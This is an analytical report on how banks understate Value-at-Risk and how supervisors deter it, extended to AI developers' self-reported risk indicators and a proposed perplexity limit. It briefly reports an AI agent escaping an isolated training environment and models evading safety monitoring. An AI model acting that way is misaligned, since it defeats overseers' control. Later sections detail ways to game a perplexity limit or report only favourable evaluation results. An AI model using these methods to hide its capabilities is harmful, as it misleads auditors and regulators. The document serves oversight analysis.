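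Deferring pay has two other drawbacks. A market shock can push an honest trader past the limit, and a trader who fears losing pay to bad luck may turn down risks the bank wants taken. Deferral also gives traders more reason to hide losses, because a trader who reports one gives up past pay as well as the job. A bank that defers pay therefore needs staff outside the desk to value the positions and confirm the trades. Without these checks, traders may gamble less but hide more losses.

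## Setting penalties and second measures so that honest reporting pays

A bank can make its traders more careful about losses by holding back part of their pay. A supervisor can similarly discourage the bank from understating VaR by setting a later penalty that outweighs the capital saved today.

### When honesty is cheaper

A bank that looks only at cost reports honestly when

capital saved today × today's cost of capital < extra chance of detection × later penalty × later cost of capital

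An honest bank sometimes has too many exceptions through bad luck, so what counts is how much understating adds to the chance of detection.

Suppose the example bank, with a true VaR of $50 million, reports $45 million for a year. It saves $47 million of capital, and its chance of leaving the green zone rises from 11% to 48%, an increase of 37 percentage points. Suppose also that a bank that leaves the zone must hold an extra $200 million of capital for a year:

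| | Cost of capital today | Cost of capital later | Gain from understating | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 10% | 10% | $4.7 million | $7.4 million |
| Crisis | 30% | 10% | $14 million | $7.4 million |

The same penalty is large enough in normal times and too small in the crisis, when it would have to be about $380 million.

Even the crisis row probably overstates the deterrent. If volatility has just doubled, a bank whose model adjusts slowly is likely to leave the green zone even if it reports honestly. Understating then adds little to the chance of detection, so the expected penalty for it shrinks towards zero. A bank that fails before the penalty is due also avoids paying it.

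### A model in which penalties work

Cuoco and Liu (2006) are more optimistic in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*. They find that capital requirements based on self-reported VaR can be very effective at both reducing a bank's risk and getting the bank to reveal it. The bank in their model dislikes risk, but its insured deposits and limited liability tempt it to gamble. It decides how much VaR to report each day and how much to invest. Exceptions raise its multiplier for the following year.

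In Cuoco and Liu's 2004 draft, the bank also pays a fine whenever a loss exceeds its reported VaR, in proportion to the excess. The fine represents damage to the bank's reputation and other action by the supervisor. Without it, the bank would report a VaR of zero. The capital requirement, combined with the fine, never increased the bank's risk or chance of default in the cases they calculated, because a bank that lost money had to sell risky assets to stay within the requirement.

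The result on honesty shows only that a fine of 1% of the excess loss stops any bank with at least a modest dislike of risk from reporting less than its 90% VaR. This doesn't guarantee honest reporting, because the rules require a 99% VaR. If profits and losses are normally distributed, the 90% VaR is only 55% of the 99% VaR, or about $28 million for the example portfolio. In one of the draft's calculations, a bank with five exceptions and the top multiplier reports about half its true 99% VaR, while a bank twice as averse to risk reports the true figure or more.

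The model also assumes that volatility is constant, that the bank can sell any asset immediately and that it never issues shares. This leaves out sudden jumps in volatility and the high cost of raising new equity, the conditions that make understating risk most attractive. The model's results are therefore better evidence for penalties in ordinary times than in a crisis.

### What the multiplier does by itself

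Suppose a bank understates its VaR by the same percentage every year, and the supervisor responds only by raising the multiplier. Using the earlier bell-curve assumptions, the example bank's average capital requirement would be:

| VaR understated by | Average multiplier, 1996 scale | Average capital, 1996 scale | Average capital, steeper scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.05 | $482 million | $482 million |
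| 10% | 3.26 | $464 million | $492 million |
| 20% | 3.67 | $464 million | $521 million |
| 30% | 3.95 | $438 million | $568 million |

On the 1996 scale, all three understatements save capital on average. The multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, so a bank that expects to reach ten anyway saves more by understating further. The only deterrent is that the supervisor can withdraw approval of the model or act against the bank in other ways.

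A bank can do better still by adjusting its figure during the year. In *Optimal Value-at-Risk Disclosure*, Seixas and Barbosa (2019) calculated the cheapest strategy. Broadly, the bank understates risk while exceptions are few and overstates it once they accumulate. This cut required capital by 4.3% on average in simulations and by 7.2% for a portfolio that tracked the S&P 500 share index. But they reset the count of exceptions to zero every 250 days. The strategy would be harder to use against a supervisor who always counts the latest 250 days, because each exception would stay in the count for a full year.

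The last column of the table uses a steeper scale, invented for this example. The multiplier starts at 2.55 and rises by 0.2 for every exception, with no maximum. An honest bank pays the same on average as before, but each understatement now costs more than it saves. If daily results have the fat tails described earlier, the multiplier would have to rise by nearly 0.4 per exception to achieve this.

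However, the steeper scale punishes honest banks severely in a crisis. An honest bank with a slow model and 12 exceptions would face a multiplier of almost 5, just when capital is hardest to raise. Penalties can also lead banks to overstate their risk. Ewerhart (2002), in *Banks, Internal Models, and the Problem of Adverse Selection*, models this behavior. In the model, banks overstate risk because the supervisor cannot tell them apart. Ewerhart notes that overstatement imposes a costly restriction on the bank's trading, and suggests that supervisors might do better to discourage it.

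### Whether existing penalties are large enough

Sizova compared how much capital banks saved by loosening their models with how much extra they had to hold because of exceptions. Since late 2013, some banks have disclosed how much their model changes altered required capital. Looser models cut required capital by more than $125 million a quarter on average, while tighter ones raised it by just over $50 million. The extra capital due to exceptions averaged at least $11 million a quarter across the 17 banks. Five of the banks never had to hold any, while Morgan Stanley's averaged nearly $50 million.

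Sizova concludes that the capital penalty is negligible for most banks. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the penalty and the saving from a looser model, because the $11 million average penalty covers all quarters and banks faced a penalty in only about 10% of them. When a bank did face one, it averaged roughly $110 million, not far below the average saving from a looser model. But the penalty ends when the exceptions drop out of the 250-day count, while a looser model keeps saving capital until the bank replaces it. Some banks presumably loosened their models as honest corrections, so the savings don't measure misreporting.

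Sizova finds that banks with more exceptions are less likely to improve their models, the opposite of what penalties should achieve. One more exception in the past year lowers the chance that a bank changes its model in a given quarter by about 10 percentage points, and the chance that it adopts a tighter one by about 4. To separate cause from effect, Sizova predicts exceptions from share-price volatility and supervisors' legal powers. This works only if volatility affects model changes solely through exceptions, which is doubtful, since a bank may put off rebuilding its model until markets calm down. The raw data also show banks adopting tighter models more often in 2007, 2008 and 2020. The multiplier therefore seems to be a weak incentive, but this evidence can't establish how weak.

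Sizova also warns that the newer Basel rules halve the addition to the multiplier for exceptions. This matters less than it appears to, because they also halve the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest addition is still a third of the basic charge. The abstract of *Evaluation of the Basel VaR-based market risk charge* criticises the older scale on similar grounds to Sizova, describing the incentive from backtesting as too weak.

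For large US banks, ordinary VaR also affects required capital less than the 1996 formula implies. According to Risk.net's *Last orders at the VAR*, the charge based on it makes up less than 10% of their capital for market risk. Other charges include one for stressed VaR, which estimates losses in a period of severe market turmoil. Understating ordinary VaR alone would therefore reduce these banks' required capital only slightly. But a biased model may lower both figures, and exceptions are counted only against ordinary VaR.

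### The suspended penalties of 2020

Sizova notes that supervisors, including the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Swiss regulator FINMA, left the pandemic exceptions of early 2020 out of that year's capital requirements. They had good reason to, because nearly every bank's model had fallen behind the market, which made the exceptions poor evidence of understatement, and because higher multipliers would have forced banks to find capital or cut trading during the crisis.

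Suspending penalties in one crisis weakens the deterrent in the next. If the example bank expects a 50% chance that penalties will be suspended again, its expected penalty drops from $7.4 million to $3.7 million, against a gain of $14 million from understating. Postponing the penalty would preserve more of the deterrent than cancelling it. But if capital costs 10% instead of 30% by the time the postponed penalty falls due, the supervisor would have to make the penalty three times as large to cost the bank the same amount.

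A supervisor could instead disregard only as many exceptions as the typical bank had. If the typical bank has five in a quarter and one bank has 11, the supervisor counts six against that bank. This spares banks hit by a shared shock but keeps the extra chance of detecting a bank that also understated its risk. It would not work if most banks understated their risk at the same time. It could also penalise an honest bank with an unusual portfolio, so the supervisor would need to check the portfolio before applying the penalty.

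### Audits

An audit can find an understatement before losses reveal it. The supervisor can then impose the penalty while capital is still expensive, which makes the penalty a stronger deterrent. Audits cost money, so the supervisor has to choose which banks to examine.

*Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004) concludes that supervisors should audit banks with the least capital most often, even though in the model these are the banks that report being safe. Suppose a safe bank must hold $4 of capital for every $100 of assets and a risky one $8. A risky bank that reports being safe saves $4 of capital per $100 of assets. If the penalty for a false report is equivalent to $10 of capital, auditing more than 40% of the banks that report being safe removes the expected gain from lying. Banks that report being risky need no audit, because no bank gains by pretending to be riskier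 than it is.

A suspiciously low risk figure is a better reason to check a bank's model than a high one, although supervisors naturally tend to send most examiners to the banks that report the highest risk. Those banks may still need close attention for other reasons.

In Colliard's 2019 model, as Sizova describes it, the incentive is a reward for banks whose losses stay below a threshold. Prescott and Colliard both assume that banks are indifferent to risk, and find that required capital should stop rising once reported risk is high enough, because distinguishing further between very risky banks would not justify the auditing it required. In Sizova's own model, banks differ in how much they dislike risk, and more cautious banks need smaller penalties. A single penalty scale will therefore be too weak for some banks or needlessly harsh for others.

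Fines can also depend on a bank's results. Marshall and Prescott find that capital requirements alone do little to separate good banks from bad ones, and that adding fines makes this much easier. In their model, the supervisor fines low-quality banks for very high returns, since these suggest gambling. High-quality banks pay fines on lower returns, which discourages worse banks from claiming to be high-quality. A regulator would find it hard to defend fining a bank for a large profit, but unexpected gains, like unexpected losses, can reveal understated risk.

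Limited evidence suggests that more supervisors and more training for them improve risk reporting. Sizova finds that in countries with more supervisors per bank, model changes are followed by fewer exceptions and higher reported risk. More hours of supervisor training also seem to help among banks already facing a higher multiplier. But the staffing and training figures come from one international survey, so they compare a few countries that differ in many other ways.

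### When a supervisor may learn more by looking less

Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) argue in *Regulating a Model* that more monitoring isn't always better, because a bank that must show its supervisor everything it learns may choose to learn less.

In the paper's example, a bank owes $1 and can spend $1 on a project that returns either $2 or nothing. Four situations are equally likely. On average, the project gains $0.60 in the best, loses $0.20 in each of the two middle ones and loses $0.80 in the worst. The regulator wants the bank to fund the project only in the best situation. Shareholders also want it funded in one of the middle ones, because the bank's lenders would bear enough of the loss.

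The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation, or a rough one that shows only whether the situation is the worst. If the regulator sees every model, it would block the project in both middle situations if the bank built the detailed one, so the bank builds only the rough one. The regulator then allows the project whenever the situation is not the worst, because the project makes money on average. As a result, the bank invests even in the middle situation where its own shareholders lose.

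If the regulator agrees to look only at the rough model, the bank builds both and uses the detailed one to avoid that mistake. The project's average gain rises from $0.05 to $0.10. But if the bank owes $0.80 instead of $1, shareholders have less to gain from shifting losses onto lenders, and the bank builds the detailed model even when the regulator sees everything. In that case, the regulator should look at the detailed model.

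The example treats the regulator's decision as all or nothing. A bank that trades actively also needs good models to make money, which limits how much it can choose not to know. But some of the checks described earlier do create this danger. A reviewer who asks for a list of each model's known weaknesses gives the bank a reason not to look for them. The reviewer can reduce this problem by giving the bank time to fix weaknesses it reports itself and penalizing only those it hid or should have found.

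### Leverage requirements and the output floor

Penalties and audits make it more expensive for a bank to understate its risk, while a second measure of risk can reduce what the bank saves by doing so. Leitner and Yilmaz cite a 2008 paper by Blum, who showed that a minimum leverage ratio can help when a regulator has limited ability to audit or punish banks.

The risky bank that saves $4 of capital by claiming to be safe would save only $2 if every bank had to hold at least $6 for each $100 of assets, whatever its reported risk. An audit rate of just over 20%, instead of just over 40%, would then remove the gain. The drawback is that banks that really are safe would have to hold $6 instead of $4.

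The output floor in the international rules works in a similar way, but uses standard formulas that take some account of risk. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be lower than 72.5% of what those formulas give. If the formulas give $400 billion, the floor is $290 billion. A bank whose models produce $280 billion must use $290 billion, so lowering its modelled risk further doesn't reduce its capital requirement. A bank whose models produce $330 billion can still cut that figure by $40 billion before it reaches the floor. Because the floor applies to all of a bank's risks together, high figures for its loans can leave plenty of room to understate its trading risk.

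Both measures have a serious weakness, which is that a bank already at the floor or the leverage minimum can often add risk without needing more capital. Suppose the standard formula requires the same capital for two bonds, one of which could lose 2% in a bad year and the other 7%. The riskier bond pays more interest, so a bank short of capital has a reason to buy it. Under an accurate internal model, the riskier bond would require three and a half times as much capital, which would remove the advantage.

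This is the main argument for keeping internal models despite their record. McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014) give another in *Basel III C*, which is that fixed rules may crowd out banks' efforts to develop their own risk management. Using a model together with a cruder minimum preserves some of the benefit of each. To escape both, a bank needs positions that have low measured risk in its model and a low charge under the standard formula. Such positions exist, but there are fewer of them than would escape either one alone.

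### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Basel Committee's newer market-risk rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), are still not fully in force. US regulators proposed their version in March 2026 but had not finalized it by the start of December. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group that supports the proposals, explains that banks could use internal models only for market risk and would calculate capital from expected shortfall instead of VaR. The assumed holding period would vary with how long each kind of position takes to sell.

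The United States has also rejected the output floor, which leaves the European Union with a difficult choice about its own, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). Without a floor, US supervisors will have to rely more on leverage requirements, backtesting and direct review of the models.

In June the European Commission said it would delay the new market-risk framework by three years to see what the United States and Britain do (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). It is also working on permanent changes. An October workshop covered possible changes, including to a test of whether a desk's risk model explains its actual profits and losses (Wilkes, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, 2026). By early December the Commission was likely to drop a planned discount for banks using the standard formula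 (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

In July 2025, Britain announced plans to introduce most of its new rules in January 2027 and the part on internal models for market risk in January 2028.

Some banks elsewhere already follow the new rules, and their choices suggest the problem may be changing. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standard formula over internal models. In Europe, the relief granted in June has done little to encourage banks to use models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). A bank that uses the standard formula cannot lower its capital requirement by understating risk in an internal model. Its supervisor should look instead for a build-up of positions whose risk the formula underestimates.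 The supervisor can use the bank's internal risk figures to find them, since understating those figures no longer reduces the bank's capital requirement.

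## Applying the checks to AI developers' risk indicators

A supervisor can trust a bank's internal risk figures more once they no longer affect its capital requirement. The figures that AI developers report about their own models are seldom free of such consequences, because developers use them to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or sell.

### What carries over from banks

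Many leading AI developers have published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. The frameworks also set out how and when the developer will test for these capabilities. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much the help raises their success rate. That increase is a risk indicator, a measurement that shows when a risk is nearing a level that requires action.

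The developer sets the threshold, chooses the test and reports the result. A bank has less freedom over its capital requirement, because the Basel Committee sets the formula and a supervisor approves the model.

A developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to delay a release, tighten its security or restrict who can use the model. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). By analogy with Begley and colleagues' argument about scarce capital, a month's delay hurts a developer most when a competitor is about to release a better model, so reviewers should look hardest then at results just under a threshold.

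Unlike banks, developers also want their models to score high on tests of general ability, which attracts customers, but low on tests of dangerous ability, where high scores trigger restrictions. The same skill often counts in both. For example, a model that is good at finding faults in software is also useful to a hacker. A reviewer can therefore compare the programming skill a developer describes to customers with the hacking skill it reports. A large gap needs explaining, as does a reported VaR far below an outside estimate.

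### Why incidents come too late to test an indicator

Backtesting works for VaR because trading desks produce a profit or loss every day. AI developers have no equivalent daily result, and most of their indicators measure what a model can do rather than predict how often something will go wrong.

Suppose a developer does use its indicator to forecast 1 serious incident per 1,000 deployments, where a deployment means one customer setting the model to work on one task, but the true rate is 2 per 1,000. Over 9,000 deployments, the expected number of incidents is 9 under the forecast and 18 under the true rate. If a reviewer flags the forecast whenever there are 15 or more incidents, the reviewer will flag it about 79% of the time when the true rate is double the forecast, and 4% of the time when the forecast is right. These rates roughly match the standard used earlier for catching a bank that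 understates its VaR.

The same test for a forecast of 1 in 10 million needs 10,000 times as many deployments:

| | Forecast of 1 in 1,000 | Forecast of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments needed | 9,000 | 90 million |
| Incidents expected if the forecast is right | 9 | 9 |
| Incidents expected if the true rate is double | 18 | 18 |
| Time needed at 100,000 deployments a day | About 2 hours | About 2.5 years |

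Two and a half years is longer than most models stay in use, and a new model needs a new count. The bigger problem, shown in the third row, is that for both forecasts about 18 serious incidents have to happen before the reviewer can be fairly confident that the rate is double the forecast. A bank can survive 18 exceptions, but if a serious incident means an attack that kills thousands of people, nobody would accept waiting for 18 of them to test the indicator.

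A clean record is weak evidence of how often such rare events occur. If the true rate is 2 in 10 million, 5 million deployments have a 37% chance of passing without an incident. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million deployments without an incident.

These figures also assume that someone notices every incident and that incidents are independent. If half go unnoticed, a true rate of 2 per 1,000 appears to match the forecast of 1 per 1,000, much as customer fees made understated VaRs look accurate. And if one user publishes a way around a model's safeguards, hundreds of incidents may follow from that single flaw. They are then weaker evidence of the underlying rate than the same number of independent incidents would be.

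Developers can test a forecast of serious incidents sooner by counting minor ones. If there are 1,000 minor incidents for every serious one, a forecast of 1 serious incident in 10 million deployments implies 1 minor incident in 10,000, and 90,000 deployments are enough to test that. The weakness of this method is that the 1,000-to-1 ratio is a judgement. Danielsson raised the same objection to judging a bank's worst losses from its VaR.

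Reviewers of AI indicators therefore have to rely mainly on checks that don't require waiting for losses, such as asking when a rule changed or who ran the test.

### Rules that developers loosened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. One level, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied this standard to a model, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The policy defines these as people who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic said it would strengthen its protections as it prepared for the next level.

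The timing resembles that of JPMorgan's new VaR model, which took effect while the Chief Investment Office was over its limit. But as a precaution, Anthropic also applied ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring it. A developer that only wanted to avoid the burden of the standard could have waited for a clearer result. More likely, Anthropic wanted to bring in the standard promptly and found one part of it too hard to meet in time. A reviewer would still want to know whether Anthropic would have narrowed the standard if the release had been a year away.

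In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. That is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. By 2026 the models had come closer to the levels at which a pause might be necessary, and competition had grown stronger.

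In April 2025, OpenAI added a related exception to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The exception is at least public, and OpenAI wrote it before needing it. But it makes the strictness of OpenAI's rules depend partly on its least careful competitor.

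All three changes loosened a rule, but they are well known because they drew criticism, so they can't show how often developers loosen rules under pressure. Mariathasan and colleagues compiled a long list of approved model changes at banks, but even that list did not separate honest corrections from convenient ones. A similar study of AI developers would need every revision, including those that tightened a rule, and a record of how close the developer's models were to the threshold at the time.

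### Reporting the best of several results

A developer can also choose which test result to publish, without changing the threshold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

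Even if all 27 versions were equally good, luck would give them different scores. The highest of 27 scores is typically about two standard errors above the true value, so if chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the published score would be about 20 points too high. LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied that it invites every developer to submit more models, and that the process is not unfair just because one developer chooses to test more than another.

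That paper concerns a ranking in which developers want high scores, and it is not evidence that they select results in tests of dangerous abilities. But the same arithmetic would apply if they did. Suppose a threshold is 50, a model's true score is 52, and each test has a standard error of 3. The model has a 25% chance of scoring below 50 on one test. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance that it is below 50 rises to 77%, even though all five results could be genuine.

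METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined a developer's own conclusion more directly in a review published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

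Similarly, a bank whose VaR model has produced no exceptions in a calm year may well be safe, but the model has not yet been tested in the conditions where it would matter. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and thought, based on them, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who sees only what the developer publishes should allow for the possibility that its monitoring is weaker than it appears.

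### Admissions that cost something

Developers have also reported results that hurt them commercially. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its 2025 framework. That level is for dangers such as a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and it requires safeguards even during development.

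A developer that always understated its risk indicators would not have announced either result. Both companies have also slowed their own work. Besides OpenAI's pause in September, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI systems that improve themselves.

The admissions harm developers less than they first appear to, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities. Outside tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, can help determine whether the claim is true.

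These cases show that developers report some unwelcome results, just as banks often overstate their VaR. They don't show what a developer would report if its model were just over a threshold, a competitor were about to overtake it and nobody else could run the test. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a large jump that would have been hard to hide from customers for long. A model slightly over a threshold would be a better test of a developer's honesty, but outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

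### Legal thresholds for computing power and revenue

Some laws apply only to developers or models above a certain size. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If developers limited training to avoid these rules, the number of operations used to train models would cluster just below the thresholds, as banks' total assets did under the Dodd-Frank Act.

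Nobody has shown such bunching among AI developers. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. More efficient training methods are a simpler explanation for this than bunching below the threshold. In many cases the company used considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and a developer avoiding the threshold would have no reason to stop far short of it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did exceed the threshold, so the company doesn't seem to be avoiding it altogether.

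Bunching would also be hard to detect with so few models. If a smooth curve predicts two models just below a threshold, chance will put five or more there about one time in twenty. The studies of trading desks had thousands of observations, while only a handful of companies train models of this size. There is even less to study around the $500 million revenue threshold, because the leading developers earn far more than that and a smaller company would usually lose more by holding back sales than it would save on compliance.

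The disclosure does reveal a different problem with fixed thresholds. If developers can build leading models with less computing power each year, a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models over time, even if nobody tries to avoid it. A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which gives the smaller model abilities that its own training compute does not reflect.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

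OpenAI has proposed a limit tied more closely to what a model has learned. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

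Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, the developer takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

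perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A better model gives the right tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. The limit is therefore a minimum, and a developer close to the limit wants to report a higher figure.

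Developers calculate perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that this stage produces. Perplexity also reflects more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power does not capture. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that perplexity is harder to manipulate than a developer's written argument that its model is safe, because it is a number.

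OpenAI published its own perplexity figures with the proposal, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors where it stood. The company collected them before any limit existed, so it had no reason yet to make its models look worse. Once developers had to keep perplexity above a limit, it might no longer track capability as it did in those figures, an example of Goodhart's law.

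### Progress that perplexity does not record

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most important is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from feedback on its results. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests:

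| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit that required a loss of at least 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

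OpenAI's history suggests how long such a gap can last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the company's published figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and hardly anything else over that period, even though OpenAI's models improved greatly through later stages of training. Pretraining has advanced quickly since then, so the same limit would have a much stronger effect now.

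Even a developer that respects the limit wants a better model, so it will put more effort into the stage of training that the limit does not cover. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, reports that Kaplan expects this and thinks it could increase the risk of models behaving in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could then push developers towards the riskier method, as a leverage requirement can push a bank at the minimum towards riskier bonds.

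### Raising perplexity without weakening the model

Kaplan's other objection is that a developer could easily avoid the limit by making its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite.

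Anyone checking the model would spot that quickly. A milder trick is to mix the model's predictions with noise. Suppose the limit requires a loss of at least 0.90 and the model's true loss is 0.87. The developer adds a step that takes 95% of each prediction and spreads the other 5% evenly over all possible tokens. The probability of nearly every correct token falls by about 5%, which adds 0.05 to the loss:

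0.87 − ln 0.95 ≈ 0.92

The model now meets the limit, but the developer can remove the extra step after the test, and the model will be as capable as before.

Other methods are harder to call cheating. The developer can change how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose the losses on all the tokens in a 5,000-character passage add up to 1,200:

| Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Perplexity | Loss per character |
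|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.24 |

Longer tokens raise the model's perplexity on the passage from 2.7 to 3.3, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Developers have good reason to use longer tokens, since the model then needs fewer steps to write the same text. A rule based on loss per character would remove this loophole.

The choice of test text also matters, because some texts are much easier to predict than others. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal explains that outsiders can therefore compare only the shapes of the companies' curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts. The third party would have to keep the texts secret, because otherwise a developer could get a worse score by leaving similar material out of its training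 data.

A developer might also train its model on a task other than predicting the next token, such as predicting several tokens at once or filling in missing words. Larsen and colleagues doubt that it would always be clear whether such a change counts as gaming. Banks have similar freedom when they choose how many years of prices to use in a VaR model.

Developers could also use timing to stay under a limit. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining some models after the first version. If a limit applied only at the end of the first round, a developer could measure then and keep training. The reported figure would be correct for the day of measurement, like that of a bank that shrinks its positions on December 31.

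### How much the objections weaken the proposal

Anyone can check the arithmetic of these tricks, which matters because Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor and readers might suspect a commercial motive for the criticism. But Kaplan's argument does not establish that developers would get away with the tricks. Gaming has almost no downside for a developer only if nobody inspects the model. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the most blatant gaming and could then improve the standard. They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and also give the model a little more training to try to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden. The noise trick would fail under these checks, but an unusual training objective might still work.

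Pachocki acknowledged several of the problems in the original proposal, including the difficulty of comparing companies and progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would still be worth having if a reasonable third party administered it. They worry more that developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then apply them all at once when the limit loosens. Perplexity could therefore stay steady while developers became increasingly able to build much stronger models quickly.

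According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. The Rundown AI reports that Pachocki had argued in September that voluntary commitments should become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, but gave no numerical trigger for a pause. Banks' experience suggests that these details matter more than the choice of measure. National Australia Bank's VaR limit did not help once managers routinely approved breaches.

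Kaplan would track loss alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to avoid safety monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside each company and verify the figures for models that the public can't use. For capability, Kaplan suggests a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, explains that it combines many tests into one score by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability. A model does not have to take every test, because the method places models and tests on a common scale.

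That flexibility means the choice of tests also needs checking, because it can affect the score. Anthropic calculates its own version using both internal and public tests, so the scores in the table above are a developer's own figures. A version run by outsiders would be better for enforcing a limit. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates that the leading models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. If a developer's models kept pace with that trend while its reported perplexity stayed just above the limit, a reviewer would know that the limit was not capturing the improvement. The reason might be reinforcement learning or a manipulated figure, and an auditor with access to the training records could find out which.

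### A procedure for AI risk indicators

The bank evidence supports five steps for anyone who sets or reviews a limit on an AI risk indicator.

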